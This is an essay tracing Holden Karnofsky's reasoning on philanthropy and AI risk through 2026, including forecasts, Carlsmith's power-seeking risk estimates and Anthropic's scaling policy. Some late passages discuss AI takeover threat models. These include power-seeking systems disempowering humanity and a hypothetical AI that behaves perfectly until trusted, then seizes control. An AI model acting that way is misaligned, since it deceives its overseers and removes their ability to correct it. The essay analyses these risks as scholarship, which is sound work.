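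His objection barely weakens the case for GiveWell's health programmes, where experts and track records concern outcomes that people can observe. It weakens the case for Karnofsky's space charity much more, because nobody has a track record of improving the next million years. The dispute is still open. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred invited replies to DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique (*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, 2026).

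## Making AI a priority and dividing the money, 2015 to 2018

While Karnofsky was developing his views on cluster thinking, he was gaining influence over far more money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had promised to give away most of their fortune, and in 2011 they started a foundation called Good Ventures. That year GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project for causes that lacked the proven results GiveWell normally required. GiveWell and Good Ventures worked together, and in 2014 they named their partnership the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky led it and looked for causes that were important, neglected by other funders and tractable, meaning a funder could make real progress on them. In 2016 he announced that AI would be a major priority.

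### The case he made in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Machines that could do most of the jobs people held in 2016, at about the same cost, would probably qualify. So would machines that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology with effects on that scale. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and applied his 2014 idea of robustness to this forecast. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

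The survey Karnofsky trusted most had asked leading AI researchers when the chance of machines doing most human jobs would reach 10%. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were his friends. They and three colleagues listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list was not clearly long, no item on it clearly needed decades of work, and the group's combined estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more. The list was still private, and Karnofsky did not expect to convince outsiders.

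Karnofsky also explained why this was not Pascal's mugging. He still rejected the argument that a probability must be fairly high because nobody can show that it is low. But his own estimate depended on what he found, and a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems would have lowered it. He thought he could tell 10% apart from smaller probabilities, and gave lab-grown meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. These are good reasons to take the 10% seriously, but they only concern whether transformative AI will arrive. A donor also needs to know how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much a grant would reduce that risk, and Karnofsky gave no figure for either.

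Karnofsky set out the rest of the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse technologies that AI made possible, and that a capable system might cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He knew of no private funder working on these risks on a similar scale except Elon Musk, who was by then focusing on OpenAI.

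Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened his old objection that technical work done too early would be wasted. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal. He thought that even if work on these problems failed, it would help build a field that might be useful later.

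None of this relied on counting future generations. Karnofsky argued that the stakes were so much higher than in any area of US policy he had considered that they more than made up for a 10% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 5% chance of killing everyone, with each person losing 40 years of life. With 7.4 billion people alive, the expected loss is about 1.5 billion years of life. If $100 million in grants removes a thousandth of the risk, each year of life saved costs about $68, which is better than the roughly $100 GiveWell then estimated for malaria nets. If the grants remove only a hundred-thousandth, each year costs about $6,800. The case can therefore succeed without astronomical stakes, but only if the grants work fairly well, which was what Karnofsky knew least about.

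### What changed his mind

Karnofsky had known the arguments about AI since 2007. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he wrote that he had given most weight to how few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He explained in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that computer scientists ignored MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, because they had strong counterarguments. His 2012 distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at those counterarguments.

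In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the concerns. In June 2014, the month he published the essay on cluster thinking, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting useful work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. It attracted a lot of praise, although Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it because it made much the same arguments as MIRI, only more clearly. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms of the book weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico then persuaded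 him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He largely dropped the tool objection. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning was producing systems that people found very hard to inspect. He also thought MIRI had become better run. By accepting that machines' values were a real problem, he in effect gave up his 2012 estimate that the difference between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would very probably not matter. He kept his objection to arguments from tiny probabilities, but he had learned from getting to know MIRI's staff that they usually argued for chances of at least 1% or 10%. He still thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities.

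The case had grown stronger in one respect by Karnofsky's 2014 standard, because the work on timing made an important step less uncertain. It is less clear that anyone had reached the same conclusion independently. Several of the people who influenced him most were friends, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead. He acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber", and to guard against it Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle for conversations, looking especially for sceptics. It had held 25 conversations by the time he wrote. The researchers were less hostile than he expected, but most had thought little about the question, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Learning that most of these experts had not considered the argument removed a reason to doubt it, but did not show that they would agree with it.

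Karnofsky's reading of history had also made him more optimistic about what people can achieve by reasoning alone. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had argued from simple premises for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, at a time when many people found his conclusions repugnant. Karnofsky now thought that a simple, logical argument with a surprising conclusion deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it. He still wanted a thorough investigation before he bet on one, so he still applied regression to normality, but less strictly. AI was one of his examples of why such arguments deserve attention, and his new respect for them had in turn made him more receptive to the case for AI. He acknowledged that the changes in his views had partly driven one another, so they support the priority less than they would if he had reached them independently.

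### Betting on weak evidence

In *Hits-Based Giving*, an April 2016 Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky said he was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. His examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He argued that funders who want results like these should not demand strong evidence or defer to experts. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought a compromise between many perspectives was usually defensible but rarely outstanding.

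That is hard to reconcile with cluster thinking. Karnofsky answered that funders can take risks without being arrogant. He said they should understand a cause deeply or trust someone who does, look for the best counterarguments, consider the worst plausible outcome and be open about their doubts. He also said they should avoid deception and coercion, which addresses his earlier worry about people who let one goal override every other principle. The 2014 essay had already made an exception for promising ideas that were probably flawed.

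But once experts and conventional wisdom count for less, avoiding a persuasive mistake depends mainly on the judgement of the few people making the decision. The historical record is of limited help because it consists of successes. Karnofsky admitted that this could mislead, but said he had picked them from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. Even so, the Green Revolution is weak evidence of how well donors can prevent a disaster that has never happened.

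Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, now has a slightly more cautious policy. Its *Hits-Based Giving* still aims to maximise expected value, but treats uncertainty as a practical reason to favour safer grants, because staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. This is close to Karnofsky's position in 2011.

### Dividing a budget between worldviews

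Karnofsky did not want to give all the money to AI, however strong the case for it was. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several plausible worldviews instead of giving it all to the one judged best. His clearest example compared campaigns against cages for hens with malaria nets. The campaigns seemed to buy a year of hen life for about a cent, while the nets bought a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, but if chickens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none.

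His first argument was that a cause can absorb only so much money before the returns fall. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times the money might do only twice as much good. Open Philanthropy illustrated the point with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. The first row of this table is that example, and the others change how much better the best view is:

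| Value of the best view (each other view = 1) | One share of money to each of ten views | All ten shares to the best view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 109 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,009 | 20,000 |

The case for dividing the money is stronger if the estimates are mistaken. Suppose one view is really worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing, but the funder doesn't know which views these are. Dividing the budget then achieves at least 1,008, while concentrating it achieves about 208 on average.

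The argument fails if the best view is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky recognised that it needs views of roughly similar value. He thought they were, and said his reason was probably something like cluster thinking. He disagreed with people who would focus on the far future even if there were a 99% chance that the case for doing so was wrong. So the expected-value argument for dividing the money already depends on cluster thinking to shrink the enormous differences between causes. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that they may not shrink enough. It extrapolates from Open Philanthropy's own figures to estimate that cage-free campaigns are about 10,000 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, and perhaps 100 times after adjusting for robustness.

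Dividing the money loses at most half of what concentrating it would achieve, and Karnofsky used this in an argument about fairness. People with different values, before knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets the money will fund everyone's most important causes until the returns fall sharply. The rich person would lose no more than half, and the others would gain a great deal. This argument works well for real disagreements about values. It is less convincing when worldviews are competing guesses about facts, because declining to fund a guess is not unfair to anyone.

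He also wanted to keep his options open. He had just changed his mind about AI and expected to change it again. A funder with staff and contacts in several fields can expand quickly in whichever looks best later. He did not think these arguments applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

Worldview diversification resembles cluster thinking because it keeps one uncertain view from dominating, however much is at stake according to that view. But a cluster thinker combines the views to make each decision, whereas a funder who diversifies divides the money among worldviews and spends each share according to one of them. This limits the size of each share but not the reasoning used to spend it, so a grant-maker spending the long-term share can accept an astronomical-stakes argument in full and fund a project that is worthless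 according to every other worldview. Conversely, a project that is fairly good on every view, which a cluster thinker might choose, could receive no money from any share.

### The 2018 shares and what happened to them

By 2018 Karnofsky was planning to give each worldview its own share of the money, partly because he saw no neutral way to compare them. The choice of unit can change the priority even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a person, and otherwise it doesn't matter. If you measure in human lives, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a person on average, and chickens become the priority because a dollar can help so many of them. If you measure in chicken lives, a person is worth either at most 100 chickens or an astronomical number, and the second possibility makes people the priority.

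He expected to make roughly these recommendations to Moskovitz and Tuna, who had the final say:

| Purpose | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Improving the long-term future, including work on AI | Probably more than 50% of all available money |
| Straightforward charity, mainly GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year |
| Government policy | At least $50 million a year |
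| Farm animal welfare | A substantial amount, still undecided |

Future generations now mattered much more to the case than they had in 2016. Karnofsky's intuitions still leaned against giving great weight to people who might never exist. But he thought there was a well over 10% chance he would eventually decide that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times as much as counting only present lives would imply. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, a 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier counts as a multiplier of 100 billion, which would justify spending the whole budget on preventing extinction. He increased the long-term share because of this possibility but did not give it the whole budget. The 10% for straightforward charity was partly a check on himself, because he thought a version of him less immersed in AI would distrust a donor who gave only to speculative projects.

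Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that giving each cause a fixed amount every year leads to inconsistent trade-offs. For example, suppose adding a year of human life costs $100 this year and $200 next year, while a dollar always improves 100 years of hen life. The funder then in effect values a human year at 10,000 hen years this year and 20,000 next year. Moving $750,000 from hens to people this year, and $1 million from people to hens next year, would add 2,500 human years and improve 25 million more hen years, so both worldviews would do better by their own standards with no extra money.

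One reply is to let the worldviews trade. Karnofsky's 2018 plan already included such deals, such as increasing the share of money for long-term causes if the risk of extinction turned out to be higher than expected. Sempere answers that the outcome would then depend on arbitrary things such as each side's bargaining skill. He suspects that funders would often do better to ask themselves how much they value each kind of result, which would bring back the comparison Karnofsky was trying to avoid. Still, some trades would help every side, and a funder can look for those without making that comparison.

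Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. When donors ask how to divide their money, staff generally base their advice on how credible they find each worldview overall, without a precise formula. The policy sets no percentages. Staff accept that this approach won't maximise impact by any single standard, because they think the worldviews may have no common scale. That is a fair answer to people who want a single measure, but it doesn't address Sempere's example, in which both sides gain.

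The main justification has also changed since 2016. Karnofsky started from expected value and suspected that the worldviews were of roughly similar worth. Coefficient Giving now finds the most compelling reason in moral philosophy, and holds that worldviews can differ about what kind of thing matters. On that view, nobody needs to show that the case for AI is within a factor of nine of the case for malaria nets, but it is harder to say what evidence should move money from one to the other.

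## The "Most Important Century" argument and after, 2021 to 2026

By 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend spending more than half of the available money on the long-term future, yet much of the reasoning about AI existed only in conversations. In *AI Timelines*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he recalled that he and his colleagues could not state their case clearly enough to give AI researchers and economists a fair chance to refute it. Open Philanthropy therefore set up a team to write out the arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined in 2019 and eventually led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses they were checking: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Karnofsky drew on the team's reports for a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in human history.

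### From automated research to a lasting civilisation

Karnofsky's argument, as he summarises it in *The "most important century" blog post series*, starts with AI that can automate the work of advancing science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It matters because of a feedback loop. In his illustration, eight people live on eight units of food, and each has an idea that increases the food supply by half. The supply grows to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, which is enough for 205 people with 205 ideas.

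Karnofsky thinks that for most of history, economies grew roughly through a loop in which more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which in turn produced more resources. A couple of hundred years ago population growth began to level off, so extra resources made people richer without producing many more inventors. PASTA could restore the loop, because extra resources would pay for more AIs, which would have more ideas. In standard growth models, productivity then goes to infinity within the century, which in practice means very fast growth until it hits a physical limit. Open Philanthropy's threshold for "explosive" growth was 30% a year. At that rate the world economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

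Growth that fast would bring technologies that now seem distant much sooner. Karnofsky's main example is digital people, meaning conscious people made of software who could be copied, run at different speeds and live in any virtual environment. They could spread through the galaxy and build a civilisation that lasts for a very long time. It might be free of disease and poverty, or a few people might use their control of the virtual environments to make their power permanent. If the AIs that do the research have goals incompatible with human ones, those AIs, rather than humans, might decide what the civilisation is like.

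These are Bostrom's stakes again, but Karnofsky no longer needed a tiny probability to go with them.

### When it might happen

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Three of his lines of evidence gave probabilities:

| Line of evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
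| Computing power of brains | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Base rates for ambitious technologies | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Over 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

For the second line, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. No model in 2021 was 1% as big as a human brain.

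Tom Davidson calculated base rates using only how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in and whether they have succeeded, not how AI works. Suppose the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the field's first year and falls a little with each year without success. After 65 such years, the chance in the next 15 is about 4%. Davidson also allowed for the rapid growth in computing power and the number of researchers, and his central estimate was 8%.

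A fourth line of argument came from long-run economic growth. David Roodman extrapolated the historical acceleration in growth and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson then examined the economics and found no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying it is likely.

This is the kind of support Karnofsky had asked for in 2014, but only for one claim. All three probabilities for 2036 are close to 10% or above it, so the 10% estimate barely depends on any single method. The even odds for 2060 are much less robust because they rest on the survey and the brain comparison, while base rates give 13%. Some of the surveyed researchers also gave far later dates when the question was worded slightly differently, and Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had not thought very hard.

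Karnofsky had once wanted lines of analysis "as unrelated to one another as possible". Most of the analyses he relied on here came from one organisation, which he told readers he was helping to run. He also credited much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, members of the same small circle. If people in that circle shared a mistaken assumption about how AI progresses, several reports could contain it. Outside machine learning researchers, economists and other academics reviewed the main reports, and Karnofsky thought none of their disagreements showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus. Such reviews are useful for catching errors, but reviewers who find no fatal flaw have not independently reached the same conclusion.

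### "Too wild" and "call me back when experts agree"

Many readers found the idea too wild to believe. Karnofsky replied in the series that every plausible view of the future is wild. Even if people begin to settle the galaxy 100,000 years from now, we still live in the brief period before a nearly lifeless galaxy becomes populated. Today's economic growth can't be normal either, because growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would make the economy about 10⁸⁶ times as large, and the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms for that.

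Karnofsky is right that our era is unusual, but an era of 10,000 years contains a hundred centuries. His reply removes a reason for dismissing the argument about this century, but the positive case still depends on the forecasts. His advice to readers was also fairly tame. He told them to take robustly good steps and not to rush into action, because many actions could make things either better or worse. Under his 2014 rule, regression to normality, strange practical implications need extra support, and this advice was not very strange.

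The lack of expert agreement is harder to deal with. Karnofsky conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and that there was no field of experts on the question. He gave three reasons for acting anyway: waiting for a field to form could take too long, publicising the hypothesis was the best way to attract someone who could refute it, and a person who always waits for consensus will never be early to notice something important. He thought it was "OK to be at some risk of self-delusion", given how much might depend on being right.

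The last reason is in tension with the 2014 essay, which held that high stakes shouldn't make up for weak support. It is a good reason to investigate, publish and commit part of a budget, but it is less useful for deciding how strongly to believe the conclusion, since the harm of overlooking a hypothesis doesn't make the hypothesis more probable.

### The danger as a chain of steps

Nearly all this evidence concerns when AI will arrive. For the danger, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report that multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

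| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
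| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This is pure sequence thinking, with the same structure as the cryonics calculation that Karnofsky had criticised. Raising every probability by ten percentage points (capped at 100%) gives about 13%, and lowering them all by ten gives under 2%. Neither result is anywhere near Pascal's mugging, but a single wrong estimate could change that. If the probability of the third step should be 1%, the total falls to about 0.13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

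Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own estimates. These ranged from below one in a million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to above three-quarters (Nate Soares of MIRI). Under Karnofsky's 2014 model, an estimate that uncertain should carry little weight.

Thorstad mainly objects to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking. Power is useful for many goals, but concluding that machines would disempower humanity requires a much stronger claim, and Thorstad thinks Carlsmith offers little evidence for it. Carlsmith can reply that he assigned probabilities of only 65% and 40% to the steps involved. That helps against a charge of overconfidence, but does less to meet Thorstad's objection about evidence.

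Thorstad also doubts explosive progress. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that good ideas get harder to find. Improving computer chips at the same pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Shulman has used the same history to argue the opposite. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over that period. If the supply of AI researchers grows with the chips that run them, it will easily outpace the rising difficulty. Shulman's argument seems strong for chips and software. It is weaker where progress depends on factories or slow experiments, and Thorstad expects bottlenecks of that kind.

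Karnofsky's own argument for the danger assumes less than either of them discusses. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said the entire case for extreme concern could be made for AI that never becomes smarter than people. Such systems could be copied until they outnumbered humanity. This argument avoids disputes about superintelligence, though the copies would still need a reason to turn against people.

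Another of Thorstad's papers, *High Risk, Low Reward*, challenges the claim that the stakes are astronomical. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. If the risk is 1% per century, the same change raises the expectation from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, and it becomes vast only if the danger is temporary. For example, if the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, removing a 20% risk now adds 2,000 expected centuries.

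Karnofsky's series offers a reason to expect such a drop, because a civilisation of digital people might be extremely stable. But this part of his argument has the least evidence. Someone who finds it unconvincing can still worry about AI for the sake of people alive now, as he did in 2016.

### The perils of maximising

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) returned to his old doubts about following one goal wherever it leads. He applied them to effective altruism, the movement that grew up around organisations like GiveWell. He argued that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise "good", but they cannot define or measure it, and they disagree about it.

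Karnofsky noted that some effective altruists think a future with more people is better and others think it is worse, so consistent maximisers from the two camps ought to be enemies. He also found it unclear whether utilitarianism tells people to keep promises, or to be honest when a lie would raise more money. Even if 80% of a community's utilitarians chose honesty, he argued, the other 20% could make the community untrustworthy. He thought effective altruism had mostly avoided these problems because its members were moderate people with mixed values, and that its ideas did little to protect it.

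One commenter thought Karnofsky had the pressures backwards, since the wish to be liked and live a normal life already pushes people towards moderation. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, objected by contrast that effective altruism does not require maximising and that maximising had already done substantial damage. Two months after Karnofsky's essay, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. Karnofsky said that if he rewrote the essay, he would make the part about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring.

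The essay restates the 2014 worry about fanatics but relies more on character than on a rule for weighing evidence. It sets limits on what people may do for a cause but says little about which cause to choose.

### From funding AI safety to working at Anthropic

Karnofsky stepped back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI directly, spent time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in it. He disclosed this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, where he argued for working at Anthropic and said he was "not exactly a neutral party".

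Karnofsky has become much more pessimistic about the risk since 2016, when he thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. In the 2025 interview he rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten and gave roughly even odds of things going well if people stay this reckless. He did not derive these odds from a model, and they cover the whole outcome, including human misuse of power, so the other half is not a probability of extinction.

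He has changed less on uncertainty. He told Wiblin and Harris that he sympathises with people who would rather adapt to problems as they appear, and that he would be tempted to work on something else if he thought the world could do that with AI. His case for preparing early depends on progress becoming too fast for adaptation, so the feedback loop in the 2021 series matters for tractability as well as for the size of the stakes.

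He now favours mostly modest actions. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compared them with Open Philanthropy's campaigns for cage-free eggs, which won pledges from companies because the change was cheap. He wants AI developers to adopt safety measures that cost little and help somewhat, although he thinks only government rules can make the risk low. He also described how people might succeed despite handling things badly. If human-level AIs are safe enough to use for even a few months, they could do millions of person-years of safety research before anything more dangerous arrives. Adopting many modest measures fits cluster thinking well, because some of them can help even if any one forecast is wrong.

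Working at a leading AI company is riskier. Karnofsky argues that such a company can develop safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and tell the world what advanced systems can do. Critics reply that the company also speeds up the AI race. He answers that most competitors don't want to slow down, so they would welcome Anthropic's departure and hire its staff. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concerns left the industry.

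That is plausible for one company, but it doesn't settle whether joining is good. The benefits require the company to stay competitive, keep prioritizing safety under commercial pressure and persuade rivals to copy it, and they must outweigh the acceleration it causes. In 2023 Karnofsky himself stressed how much harm an AI company could do. Outside opinion should count heavily in judging this chain of claims, given his stake.

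The dispute became a practical one in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required specific safeguards at each level of capability and led many people to believe that the company would pause if it could not meet them. The new version, whose development Karnofsky led according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, replaces that commitment with published goals and risk reports. The company argued that pausing while others continued would let less responsible developers take the lead, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level.

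Karnofsky also pointed to a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that pausing in such conditions would look like raising a false alarm.

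Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous. Karnofsky's own 2014 argument about impaired judgement supports the critics. A drunk person standing on a ledge does better with a limit set beforehand than with one chosen in the moment, and a company racing for revenue also has reason to distrust its judgement. Karnofsky can fairly answer that a badly chosen limit distorts judgement too, and he says he felt that pressure at Anthropic. External reviews of the risk reports could replace some of the lost protection if the reviewers are free to report unwelcome findings.

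### The forecasts in late 2026

Evidence about timing is now far more direct than anything Karnofsky had in 2021. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

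OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from the same month, covers work inside the company. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

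These results make Karnofsky's 10% chance by 2036 look too low and his 2060 date for even odds look late. They greatly strengthen "AI soon". They also give some support to "AI fast", because AI already does part of the research that improves AI, which is the beginning of the loop he described. The new evidence is more independent of Open Philanthropy's 2021 reports than those reports were of one another, but it is not completely independent. Cotra has since joined METR, and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates of its agents' performance.

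The later links depend on things these tests do not measure. Success at software research does not show that AI can run slow laboratory experiments or build factories, and the world economy is growing at far less than 30% a year. A system's capability also does not show what it would do with power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted control might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If so, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety, and sceptics could reasonably ask what observation would count as evidence against the danger.

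Tractability has improved in one respect. Karnofsky listed 39 useful projects in 2025, and he thinks researchers on most of them can tell whether they have solved their immediate problem. For example, they can measure how often a safeguard stops users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. Researchers can still only guess how much such work reduces the chance that far more capable systems take over.
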